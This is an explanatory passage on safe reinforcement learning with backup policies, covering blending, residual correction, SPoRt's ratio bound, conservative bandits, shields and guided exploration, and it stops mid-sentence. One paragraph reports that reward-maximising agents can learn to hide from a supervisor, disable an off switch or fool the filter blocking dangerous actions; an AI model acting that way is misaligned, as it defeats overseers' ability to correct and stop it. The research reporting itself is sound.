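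Early in training, the weight also jumped from step to step, which had done no harm in simulation. On the real arm, the stiffness jumped with it and the tool began to chatter, making the arm harder to control and the force readings noisier. Cramer and colleagues solved this by averaging the uncertainty over ten steps, or half a second, although this slows the response when uncertainty rises suddenly. They also raised the backup's share early in training, which made learning slower but more stable. They acknowledge that CHEQ has no theoretical safety guarantee, and they did not train a competing method on the real arm.

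### Adding a correction to the backup

In *residual learning*, the backup always acts at full strength and the learning policy adds a correction:

action = backup's action + correction

This works well when the backup is nearly right, for example when a controller can bring a part to a hole but cannot model the friction as the part goes in. The correction can then be small, so there is less to learn. But the backup always remains active, and Cramer and colleagues note that it may counteract the correction as if it were a disturbance.

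The sum is also unsafe unless something limits the correction. If the cart's backup policy outputs full braking (−1) and the correction is +1, the two cancel and the cart coasts into the wall. A method of this kind produced the failures in the last row of RL-AR's results.

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning With Uncertainty Estimation*, restrict where the agent may add a correction. Their base policy imitates recorded demonstrations. The agent follows it without changes while its uncertainty is below a threshold τ, and adds the correction otherwise. They measure uncertainty either by the distance to the nearest state in the demonstrations or by how much an ensemble of base policies disagrees. The threshold shrinks as training goes on:

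τ = U × e^(−step / decay rate)

where U is the initial threshold. With a decay rate of 400,000 steps, τ falls to 37% of U after 400,000 steps and to 14% after 800,000. Eventually the agent can correct the base policy everywhere. When Dodeja and colleagues kept τ constant, the agent hardly improved on the base policy.

This is nearly the reverse of PI-SRL, García and Fernández's algorithm that calls the backup in unfamiliar states. Here the agent explores in unfamiliar states, because the base policy is probably weakest there. That makes sense when the aim is to learn quickly and a mistake only wastes time. On a helicopter, the agent would experiment most in the states where it has no trusted action to fall back on.

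Dodeja and colleagues also train the Q-function on the total action, meaning the base action plus the correction, rather than on the correction alone. Their base policies choose actions partly at random, so the agent cannot work out the base action from the state, and the same correction may be good with one base action and bad with another. In a block-lifting task with a random base policy, an agent that learned from total actions succeeded, while one that learned only from its corrections failed to learn effectively.

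They tested the method on simulated robot arms that lifted blocks, moved cans, fitted nuts onto bolts and operated kitchen equipment. It matched or beat the other methods in the main comparisons, although success rates usually dropped at first while the agent explored. They then moved policies trained in simulation to a real arm that had to put a can in a bin. In ten trials per policy, the corrected policies kept nearly all of their simulated performance, while the base policies did poorly. They measured success but did not count dangerous actions.

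The method assumes that the base policy is correct when it is confident. In two kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included aimless movements, so a state could be close to the data even though the recorded action was useless. The agent did not improve on the base policy when it used distance to the data as the measure of uncertainty, but it did when it used the ensemble's disagreement.

### SPoRt: limiting the probability ratio

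The methods so far limit the learning policy's influence without limiting the probability of failure. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive such a limit from a safe base policy that chooses its actions partly at random. No action may be more than α times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy:

probability under new policy ≤ α × probability under base policy

for every action in every state, where α is at least 1. If the base policy coasts 10% of the time in some state and α = 1.01, the new policy may coast there at most 10.1% of the time. It may never take an action that the base policy never takes.

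The effect on a whole episode follows from multiplying probabilities. The probability of one particular run is

P(start) × P(action 1) × P(next state) × P(action 2) × P(next state) × …

Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. When we divide the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, everything else cancels. What remains is one ratio per step, each at most α. Over T steps, no run can therefore become more than α^T times as likely. This applies to every run that ends in failure, so adding them up gives

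P(failure under new policy) ≤ α^T × P(failure under base policy)

A ratio of 1.01 per step compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 over 100 steps. If the base policy fails in at most 0.9% of episodes, the new one fails in at most 2.4%. With a ratio of 1.05, the factor is about 131, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. Over 1,000 steps, even a ratio of 1.01 gives a factor of about 21,000.

Cloete and colleagues' theorem gives the same result when the environment doesn't change. Their general version also covers changes in the environment. It multiplies the base policy's failure bound by a separate factor for each step and one for the starting state. For example, if some starting states become up to twice as likely, the bound doubles.

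The agent does not need a model of the environment, but it does need a bound on how often the base policy fails. Cloete and colleagues run the base policy many times and apply a statistical formula. If N independent episodes contain no failures, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

After 10,000 such episodes, ε is about 0.0016 at the 99.99999% confidence level they use. A similar formula allows for some failures. Someone with a real machine would have to run it thousands of times before training the new policy.

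To enforce the ratio, the agent adjusts the learning policy at every step to the closest action distribution that satisfies the limit, then draws its action from that distribution. With normal distributions, the adjusted policy must have a smaller standard deviation than the base policy, since otherwise extreme actions could become too likely. The calculation takes milliseconds. The training algorithm Projected PPO always acts with the adjusted policy, so the bound also applies while the agent learns.

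The limit allows very little change. For a single control with normally distributed actions, α = 1.01 lets the mean move by about 1% of the base policy's standard deviation, and α = 1.12 by about 11%. A base policy that acts more randomly therefore leaves more room for improvement, while a deterministic backup, such as the cart's braking policy, leaves none.

### How much improvement the ratio allows

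Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited each episode to 21 steps. The base policy needed 14.0 steps on average and failed in at most 0.9% of episodes.

At α = 1.12, the guaranteed limit on failure was 10% and the average time to the goal fell to 13.7 steps. The 2% improvement thus required a limit eleven times as high. At about α = 1.25, the limit reached 100%.

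The robot was much safer than these limits suggest. In tests of 1,000 episodes, its estimated failure probability was below about 2.5% at every α up to 1.25. With Projected PPO, it stayed below that level even at α = 100, where the robot reached the goal in about 12 steps, 14% faster than the base policy. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and adjusted only afterwards needed 11.3 steps at α = 100, but its average path crossed the hazard and it failed far more often.

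The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, where the new policy raises the probability of the actions that lead to failure by the full factor at every step. A policy that learns to drive more precisely can differ greatly from the base policy without being more dangerous, but the ratio measures only how much the behaviour has changed, not whether the change is helpful or harmful.

### When the average is worse than either action

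The most serious weakness of averaging is that two safe actions can have an unsafe average. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. The backup policy steers fully left (−1) and the learning policy steers fully right (+1). Either action would avoid the obstacle, but with w = 0.5 they average to 0 and the car drives straight into it.

Other weights can fail as well. If the car must steer at least halfway to one side to get past, the blended action, 1 − 2w, is safe only when w is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. An agent that gradually lowers w from 1 to 0 has to pass through the unsafe values in between, so the car could crash partway through training even if it is safe at the beginning and end.

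Bayesian Controller Fusion has the same problem. If both policies have a standard deviation of 0.4, the combined distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so the agent steers towards the obstacle, and its steering varies less than it would under either policy alone. In residual learning, a full correction to the right cancels the backup's full turn to the left.

RL-AR can avoid the dangerous range if its Q-function already assigns a low value to driving straight ahead. The agent then stays with the backup, even if going right would earn more, because the first small reduction in w makes the result worse. This protection is missing if the Q-function has not yet learned about the obstacle.

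Choosing one of the two policies at random avoids the problem only if the agent follows that policy until it is past the obstacle. SPoRt instead limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the base policy does. At α = 1.12, if the base policy steers straight ahead 0.1% of the time in this state, the new policy can do so at most 0.112% of the time.

### When to blend and when to switch

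Blending is suitable when every action between two safe ones is also safe. Insulin doses often meet this condition, since a dose halfway between two acceptable ones is usually acceptable too. For the cart, any braking at least as hard as the minimum needed is safe, so the average of two sufficient braking commands is also safe. Averaging a sufficient command with an insufficient one can be unsafe, as in the CHEQ example.

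Blending also helps when a sudden change of command would itself do damage. A polishing tool that abruptly changes its stiffness can chatter against the workpiece, and a car that suddenly brakes hard in a corner can skid. Rana and colleagues also argue against switching permanently to the learning policy, because the backup can then no longer help when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. A blend keeps the backup available. But the blended command changes smoothly only if the blending weight does, as in the case of the chattering arm.

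A switch is better when the choice is between distinct manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, or when only the backup's full action can still prevent a failure. An agent can also combine blending and switching by testing each blended action before taking it, and handing full control to the backup as soon as one fails. Bastani's shield could run this test because it can check any proposed action, including a blended one.

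## Choosing by how much reward may be lost

When the only harm from a mistake is lost money, an agent can choose between its policies by tracking its total reward. Conservative exploration uses this approach to keep the total from falling below a fraction 1 − α of what the backup policy would have earned. The agent tries something new only if a bad result would still leave the total at or above that limit. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy and builds up enough reward to explore later.

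### The reward allowance

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants to try new content but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of the company's revenue at any point.

They model this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which the agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, in each round and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. There are no states, so a choice has no effect on later rounds. The backup is one of the arms, here the existing website, and the agent knows its average reward μ₀. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

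sum of the average rewards of the arms chosen so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a margin of error for each of the other arms, which gives an upper and a lower estimate of its average reward. Each round then works as follows:

1. The learning policy proposes the arm with the highest upper estimate.
2. The agent adds up the lower estimates for all the arms it has chosen so far and for the proposed arm. Rounds with the backup count as μ₀.
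3. If this total meets the requirement, the agent plays the proposed arm. Otherwise, it plays the backup.

The agent's allowance is the amount by which the total exceeds the requirement. Suppose the backup earns 1 per round and α = 0.1. Each backup round raises the requirement by 0.9, so it adds 0.1 to the allowance. An untested arm might earn nothing, which would use up 0.9 of the allowance. The agent therefore has to play the backup nine times before it can try the untested arm once. If that arm does earn nothing, the total after ten rounds is 9, exactly what the constraint requires.

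Exploration uses up less as the agent learns. Once the arm's lower estimate reaches 0.6, each try uses up 0.3, or three backup rounds' worth. At 0.9 or above, it uses up nothing. The agent also applies the new estimate to earlier rounds. If it has already tried the arm 20 times, raising the lower estimate from 0 to 0.6 reduces the amount those rounds used up from 18 to 6, so the agent gets 12 back.

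The lower estimates can take a long time to rise. With four alternatives, 99% confidence and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas gives a margin of 0.63 after 100 tries, so an arm that has averaged 0.6 would still count as zero.

### What the constraint costs

The regret here is the reward that the agent loses compared with always playing the best arm. With K alternatives to the backup and n rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most a constant times

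√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows very slowly with n. An ordinary bandit algorithm has the first term too. The second term is the price of the constraint, and it doubles whenever α is halved. For K = 4, n = 10,000, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the two terms are 200 and 80, leaving out constants and L. At α = 0.01, the second term is 800. With a million rounds, the first term rises to 2,000 while the second hardly changes.

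A simpler approach is to play the backup until the allowance covers the most that could be lost in all the remaining rounds, and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), which gives 4,000 in the example with 10,000 rounds.

They also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that meets the constraint, there are arms for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

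K / (51.5 × αμ₀) and √(Kn) / 7.2

This holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only on average and only in the last round. In the worst case, every algorithm has extra regret that grows as 1/α, and Conservative UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the price hardly depends on the number of rounds. Suppose the best arm earns Δ more per round than the backup. After t rounds of exploration, an ordinary bandit algorithm has lost roughly √(Kt) compared with the best arm. But the best arm earns Δ + αμ₀ more per round than the constraint requires, so the agent's shortfall is about

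√(Kt) − (Δ + αμ₀) × t

With the numbers above and Δ = 0.1, this is 2√t − 0.15t. It peaks at 6.7 after 44 rounds and then falls, because the agent has begun to favour good arms. Each backup round saves 0.05, so about 133 of them cover the shortfall, however long the agent then runs. Playing the backup first and then exploring freely is therefore nearly optimal after all, provided the agent knows Δ and stops playing the backup after about 133 rounds.

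Yang and colleagues' sharper bounds also show that the price depends on how good the backup is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

KΔ / [αμ₀ × (αμ₀ + Δ)]

which is 53 for Δ = 0.1 and 13 for Δ = 0.01. An agent with a nearly optimal backup loses little by playing it.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the backup earned 0.5 per round, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. At α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the ordinary algorithm. An earlier algorithm that restricts only the final total had lower regret because it could explore heavily at the start and make up the loss later, but the company in the example might not survive that long.

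### When the backup's value is unknown

A company usually has years of data about its existing policy, but a new market or product can make that data out of date. Conservative UCB can instead estimate the backup's mean reward, μ₀, as it learns. It then uses the upper estimate of μ₀ to set the requirement, and the regret bound is of the same order as when μ₀ is known.

Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that estimating the rewards of the backup and the proposed action separately can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the backup earns between 0.8 and 1.2, the proposed action is identical to it, and α = 0.1. The lowest value of the proposal minus 90% of the highest value of the backup is 0.8 − 1.08 = −0.28, so the proposal appears to use up allowance. But because the two actions earn the same reward, the proposal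 adds 10% of that reward to the allowance, which is at least 0.08.

Cheng's method instead calculates the difference between the two actions under each plausible description of the rewards and takes the lowest result. A further version recalculates past rounds with the latest data. In a simulation with α = 0.05, 20 earlier observations and 200 new rounds, the agent played the backup in the following shares of rounds:

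| Method | Earlier data on varied actions | Earlier data on the backup only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Direct comparison | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Direct comparison, past rounds recalculated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

None of these versions broke the constraint in 256 runs. When the data covered only the backup policy, an unconstrained algorithm broke it in 16.4% of runs. The simulations met the method's assumptions of linear rewards and a known noise level, so they did not test what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

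### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit problem, playing the backup always adds to the allowance, but this is not always true when actions change the state. A shop that orders no stock this month saves the cost of the order but starts the next month with empty shelves. Even if the backup then takes over, it earns less than if it had been in charge all along.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare whole policies instead of single actions. For tasks without episodes, they considered four ways to state the constraint:

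- Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards ignores how badly a policy may do before it settles down.
- Comparing actual rewards is too strict, because even the best policy can fall short through bad luck.
- Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done is sensible in principle, but the agent sees only one run and cannot estimate this average reliably.
- Taking the sequence of policies that the agent has actually used, and comparing its expected total with the backup's, avoids these problems.

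They chose the last of these. Their algorithm CUCRL2 learns a model of the environment with margins of error and divides time into stretches. At the start of each stretch, it finds the policy that would earn the most if the model's uncertainties all turned out favourably. It then evaluates this policy under the least favourable assumptions. For a stretch of T steps, the policy counts as earning at least

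T × (pessimistic average reward per step) − (largest loss from a bad starting state)

With 100 steps, a pessimistic average of 0.5 and a possible loss of 3 from the starting state, this is 100 × 0.5 − 3 = 47. If the total for all stretches meets the constraint, the agent follows the new policy for the whole stretch. Otherwise, it follows the backup. Because the agent must decide in advance, CUCRL2 limits each stretch to one step more than the previous one.

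If the backup's value is unknown, the agent assumes the highest plausible value for what the backup would have earned and the lowest for what it did earn. Garcelon and colleagues call this very pessimistic. These assumptions count the same uncertainty twice, as in Cheng's example.

Lasting effects can also require more steps with the backup. In Garcelon and colleagues' bound for tasks without episodes, the number of these steps can grow as √T, where T is now the total number of steps. With separate episodes, it grows only logarithmically. Yang and colleagues later improved the bound for tasks with episodes by a factor of S × H², where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. This factor is 10,000 with 100 states and 10 steps. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. These algorithms all need a model or some other way to calculate pessimistic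 values. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* gives the first regret bound for a method without a model. The method reweights rewards from earlier policies to estimate what a new one would earn.

### Experiments with stock, machines and a pit

Garcelon and colleagues compared CUCRL2 with UCRL2, the same algorithm without the constraint. In one simulation, a manager decided each month how much stock to order for a warehouse with room for six items. The backup earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α tested, while UCRL2 often broke it early. CUCRL2 followed the backup for longer when α was small, before gradually coming to behave like UCRL2.

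In a second simulation, the agent had to decide when to replace worn parts in a machine. The backup policy earned a reward of 0.82, and the best policy earned 0.89. With α = 0.001, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while UCRL2 broke it 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures.

In a third test, run in separate episodes of ten steps, the agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling into a pit. The unconstrained algorithm broke the constraint 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes.

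For tasks without episodes, the theory assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from any other. In the maintenance task, the agent can recover by replacing broken parts. A wrecked helicopter stays wrecked under every policy, so the proof does not apply to helicopter control.

### Neural networks, preferences and smaller losses

*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the bandit version to problems where the best choice depends on context, such as a website choosing what content to show each user. The reward may depend on the user in ways that a linear formula cannot capture, so the method uses a neural network to predict the loss from each action. Reliable margins for the network's individual predictions are hard to obtain, so the method adds one margin to the predicted total, based on a limit on the network's overall prediction error.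 The extra loss due to the constraint again grows as 1/α, with an additional factor that is logarithmic in the number of rounds.

Sometimes the agent learns only which of two options a user prefers, such as two answers from a language model. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) show in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that the earlier test can fail here. Preferences reveal how much better one option is than another but not how good either is, so the pessimistic total may never rise enough for the agent to stop relying on the backup. Their method instead scores each option by its probability of beating the best one available, and counts only the better option in each pair. When the allowance runs out, the agent shows the backup's option next to an informative alternative. The pair is at least as good as the backup, and the agent still learns from the user's choice.

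A fraction of the backup's reward can also be a lot to lose. If the backup earns 1 per round, α = 0.1 permits a loss of 100,000 over a million rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its algorithm, DUET, chooses at random between the backup and the learning policy, at first with equal probability. When the data show that the learning policy has a large enough advantage over the backup, DUET doubles the learning policy's probability. If the learning policy does worse than expected, DUET allows it a larger learning loss but restarts it with a smaller probability. The backup itself must try every basic option now and then. In route selection, for example, each road must lie on some route that the backup uses.

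### How a crash can fit within the allowance

Most of these guarantees concern expected rewards. Cheng states that the constraint does not cover every actual sequence of rewards, so a company could meet it and still run out of cash through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the rewards actually received when the backup's reward is known and constant. *SHPRR* (2026) also limits actual losses after every round, but its agent cannot play the baseline, so it has no backup.

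Counting actual rewards still does not prevent a crash. With a backup that earns 1 per round and α = 0.1, the rule permits a crash that earns 0 once in every ten rounds. A crash that earns −99 uses up 99.9 of the allowance, and each backup round adds 0.1, so the rule permits this crash after 999 backup rounds. The allowance can also keep growing while the agent performs well, so a longer safe record can permit a worse crash.

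The constraint depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in a bandit problem does not change which arm is best, but it raises the backup's reward to 11, the requirement to 9.9 per round, and the reward for a crash from 0 to 10. The agent could then crash in every round and still meet the constraint.

Some methods prevent the agent from saving up allowed losses to use later. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α of the backup's. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to each episode, and *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to every step of every episode. These constraints limit how much expected reward any one user or patient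 can lose. But an agent can meet a constraint on expected reward and still crash. If the backup earns 100 per episode and a new policy always crashes and earns 0, an agent that picks the new policy with a probability of 10% has an expected return of 90 in every episode. It meets the constraint at α = 0.1 but crashes in one episode out of ten on average.

A reward allowance therefore suits recommendations and pricing, where a bad choice loses a little money and later sales can make up for it. If a single failure is unacceptable, the agent needs a separate limit on failures. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER has such a limit, and its regret bound compares the agent only with policies that stay within it.

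## What the learning policy can learn while the backup acts

After an intervention, the agent has data about the backup's action but none about the action the learning policy proposed. An agent that handles these data badly can come to depend on the backup's interventions, or never find out that a forbidden action is safe.

### What to store after an intervention

After an ordinary step, the agent stores the state, its action, the reward and the next state, and uses this record to update its Q-values. After an intervention there are two actions to choose from, the proposed one and the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, lists four options:

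- store the executed action with the reward that followed
- store the proposed action with that same reward
- store the proposed action with the reward minus a penalty
- store two records, the executed action with its reward and the proposed action with the penalty

Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s and can either brake or hold its speed. Braking leads to a return of 6, while holding would cause a crash and a return of −10. The agent's Q-values start at 5 for braking and 8 for holding, perhaps because holding was the better choice farther from the wall. It therefore proposes holding, and the backup brakes. If the penalty is 2 and the agent replays its records until the Q-values settle, the results are:

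| Stored after an intervention | Q-value of braking | Q-value of holding | Action the agent ends up proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 6 | 8 | Hold |
| Proposed action | 5 | 6 | Hold |
| Proposed action with penalty | 6 | 4 | Brake |
| Both records | 6 | 4 | Brake |

If the agent stores the executed action, it learns the correct value for braking but never corrects its initial estimate of 8 for holding. It keeps proposing to hold, and will crash as soon as somebody switches the backup off. If that estimate had started at 3, the agent would have learned to brake, so the outcome depends on an initial guess. If the agent stores the proposed action instead, it credits holding with the result of the backup's braking. Even if the agent also tries braking for itself, both values become 6 and it has no reason to prefer either action.

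A penalty solves this problem but can distort the policy, because it also applies to safe actions that the backup rejects by mistake. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested penalties on a simulated robot that had to visit two areas while avoiding a moving opponent. In some versions the robot submitted a ranked list of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path. Alshiekh and colleagues also warn that a penalty does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Other methods assign a value to an intervention differently. SAILR uses a fixed reward of −1, and SOOPER uses an estimate of the reward the backup will collect.

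The best action to store also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms require every recorded action to come from the current policy, which favours storing the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms can learn from the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the learned Q-function, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal.

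### How an agent comes to rely on the backup

Interventions also affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose the cart is farther from the wall and can accelerate into a state where it must brake at once. Q-learning values the acceleration using the highest Q-value in the next state, as if the agent will then choose the best action itself. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the Q-value of the next action actually taken. If the backup brakes, the Q-value of braking counts toward the value of accelerating, so the agent can learn to drive at the wall and leave the braking to the backup.

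In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that Q-learning's solution is the best policy for an environment without interventions. Sarsa's values describe the learning policy and the backup acting together, unless the algorithm draws the next action from the learning policy alone, in which case it also ignores interventions. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so being on-policy does not determine whether an agent will rely on its backup.

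Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can favour policies that avoid unwelcome interventions, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. A damaged motor changes the agent's actions before they take effect, just as an intervention does. Q-learning ignores both, so the agent does not learn to avoid damaging itself. Q-learning also needs accurate values. In the cart example, the wrong value of 8 for holding would make every action that leads to that state look better than it is.

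### Measuring performance with and without the backup

Suppose that in 10% of episodes the learning policy proposes an action that would cause a crash, and the backup prevents 99% of these crashes. Together they crash in 0.1% of episodes, but the learning policy alone would crash in 10%. The 0.1% rate measures how safe training is, but judging whether the learning policy could work alone requires the 10% rate.

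In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues measure reward and cost for the mixture of policies that acts during training. After each round, they also run the learning policy alone for 100 test episodes. One method they tested, EGPO, stayed safe throughout training, but its learning policy was not safe by itself. The same happened in one test of SAILR.

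On a real machine, testing without the backup can cause the failures the backup is meant to prevent, so such tests should take place in a simulator or under close supervision. Counting the backup's interventions is safer but less informative. A count near zero means that the learning policy rarely triggers the backup in the states it now visits, but the policy could still trigger it often in states it has not yet reached.

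### Vetoed actions and convergence

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. If the backup always vetoes holding at 5 m and the agent stores only executed actions, holding keeps its wrong value of 8. With a neural network, though, the value may drift as the network learns about similar states.

One solution is *action masking*. The agent chooses only among permitted actions, and also ignores forbidden ones when it looks up the highest Q-value in the next state. The incorrect Q-value of 8 then has no effect. Masking is practical when there are few actions to check, but harder when the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle.

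The agent can also treat the backup as part of its environment. "Propose holding" is then an action that results in braking, and the agent can try it any number of times. Alshiekh and colleagues use this idea to show that algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one. The shield must follow the same rule throughout training, and if its decisions depend on past events, the agent must be able to observe its internal state. The argument therefore does not cover a backup that is still learning or an intervention threshold that changes. The agent also learns the best policy for use with the backup, and that policy may be dangerous without it.

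### Harmless and costly vetoes

Blocking only truly unsafe actions need not reduce what the agent can eventually achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action could lead to a state from which no policy can stay safe forever. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the agent can still do anything a safe policy could do. If the learning policy comes within some margin of the best return possible with the filter, the policy and filter together come within the same margin of the best safe policy's return. The filter must stay in place after training.

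Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-wheeled car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast circles inside a wall. Their filter worked much like Bastani's shield, with a learned backup that tried to stop the car. No safety violations occurred in five runs per task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of the same algorithm without a filter. The agent also learned faster in the circling task, probably because it spent less time crashing. Another filter, which needed less computation because it used a learned safety value instead of a simulation, did not prevent every violation.

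A real backup is usually more restrictive than a perfect filter. For example, a car whose backup only brakes can never learn a route that requires a late swerve. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) likewise warns that an inaccurate shield can reject safe and optimal actions.

An agent is also less likely to correct a false alarm than a missed danger. When a safety critic rates a safe action as dangerous, the backup policy acts instead, so the agent never observes that the action was safe. It does learn from the opposite error, because it takes the dangerous action and fails. Data from similar permitted actions may eventually lower the critic's estimate of the danger, which is how SOOPER enlarges its set of safe policies.

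### Which actions the agent still explores

Even a correct veto changes how often the agent tries the remaining actions. Suppose actions run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the learning policy proposes all of them equally often, and everything above 0.2 is unsafe. The agent then has to replace 40% of the proposals:

- If the backup brakes fully, these become −1.
- If a filter picks the closest safe action, they become 0.2.
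- If the agent picks a safe action at random, they spread evenly from −1 to 0.2.

In the first two cases, the agent therefore collects a lot of data on one action. With random replacement, it explores more widely but makes less use of what it has learned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that these changes can cause problems for on-policy algorithms.

An agent that makes only small changes to the backup's actions can also get stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would be better. Suppose the backup steers left around an obstacle and the route on the right is shorter. Small changes can tighten the left-hand route, but somewhat larger ones hit the obstacle. If reaching the other side requires steering at least 0.5 further right for five steps in a row, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 will practically never produce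 those steps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does so about once in ten thousand attempts, and many of the other attempts may end in a collision. In the car-parking task, PI-SRL likewise found the shorter way around only with a σ large enough to cause collisions.

### The Actor-Advisor: putting the advice inside the policy

*Policy-gradient* algorithms adjust a policy directly, making each action more or less likely depending on the return that followed. The calculation assumes that the policy itself chose the action, which is false when a backup overrides it. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) solves this by combining the two policies before the agent chooses. For each action, the agent multiplies the learning policy's probability by the backup's, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

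Suppose the learning policy gives holding a probability of 0.8 and braking 0.2, while the backup gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, which scale to a 31% chance of holding and a 69% chance of braking. The agent draws its action from these combined probabilities and also uses them to calculate the policy update.

If the backup gives braking a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, the agent always brakes. Changing the learning policy would not change the combined probabilities, so the gradient for that step is zero. Plisnier and colleagues value this because the backup can control large parts of the environment without disturbing what the agent learns elsewhere. But the agent does not learn from these steps to brake without the backup. The returns credited to earlier actions also include rewards earned after the backup brakes, so the agent can still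 learn to rely on the backup.

The Actor-Advisor was tested on a simulated robot that had to find a charging station on a table without falling off. The backup made the robot turn whenever it was facing a nearby edge, and a simple rule helped it line up with the station. The Actor-Advisor learned faster than an ordinary policy-gradient agent whose actions the same two rules overrode. Without any advice, the agent learned slowly.

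### SaGui: a guide that explores safely

Between 2021 and 2023, several methods let a teacher take over from a student while the student learned from the resulting data. In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the teacher takes over when the student's action differs too much from its own. This rule can block good actions just because they differ from the teacher's. Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C) instead compares the estimated values of the two policies' actions, so the student can depart from a mediocre teacher when its own action looks at least as good.

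These methods need a teacher that already knows something about the task. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) proposed SaGui (short for "safe guide"), in which the teacher is a guide trained without knowing the later task. They train the guide in a simulator or laboratory, where failures are acceptable. It earns reward for moving as far as possible at each step while staying within a safety budget, so it learns to explore widely and safely. The same guide can then help students with many different tasks.

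In the real task, the student starts each episode. After the first step with any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also learns to imitate the guide, a process called *distillation*, through an addition to its reward:

training reward = task reward + β × log(guide's probability of taking that action)

The logarithm is −0.7 for an action the guide would take half the time and −4.6 for one it would take 1% of the time, so the penalty is larger for actions the guide rarely takes. The weight β rises when the student exceeds its safety budget and falls when the student is safe, so a safe student can depart from the guide more freely.

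Data from the guide can still mislead the student if the two policies behave very differently. SaGui therefore weights each of the guide's steps by

student's probability of the action / guide's probability of the action

within fixed limits. If the student would take the action 10% of the time and the guide 50%, the step gets a weight of 0.2.

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui in 2023 on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. Only SaGui and EGPO kept the average cost within the budget throughout training, and EGPO had the advantage of an expert trained on the actual task. Unlike EGPO, SaGui also produced a student that was safe when acting alone.

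Other versions showed why the agent needs data from both policies. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and optimal policy. When only the student acted, it eventually learned a safe policy but exceeded the budget early in training.

SaGui assumes that a behaviour has the same safety cost in the laboratory as in the real task. The guide takes over only after a cost has occurred, which can limit the total cost of an episode but cannot prevent a crash that comes without warning.

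### A lane-changing teacher that steps back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, apply similar ideas to changing lanes on a motorway. Qisong Yang, the lead author of the SaGui papers, is one of the co-authors. Their method, SRATRL, measures danger by how closely the car follows or leads another vehicle:

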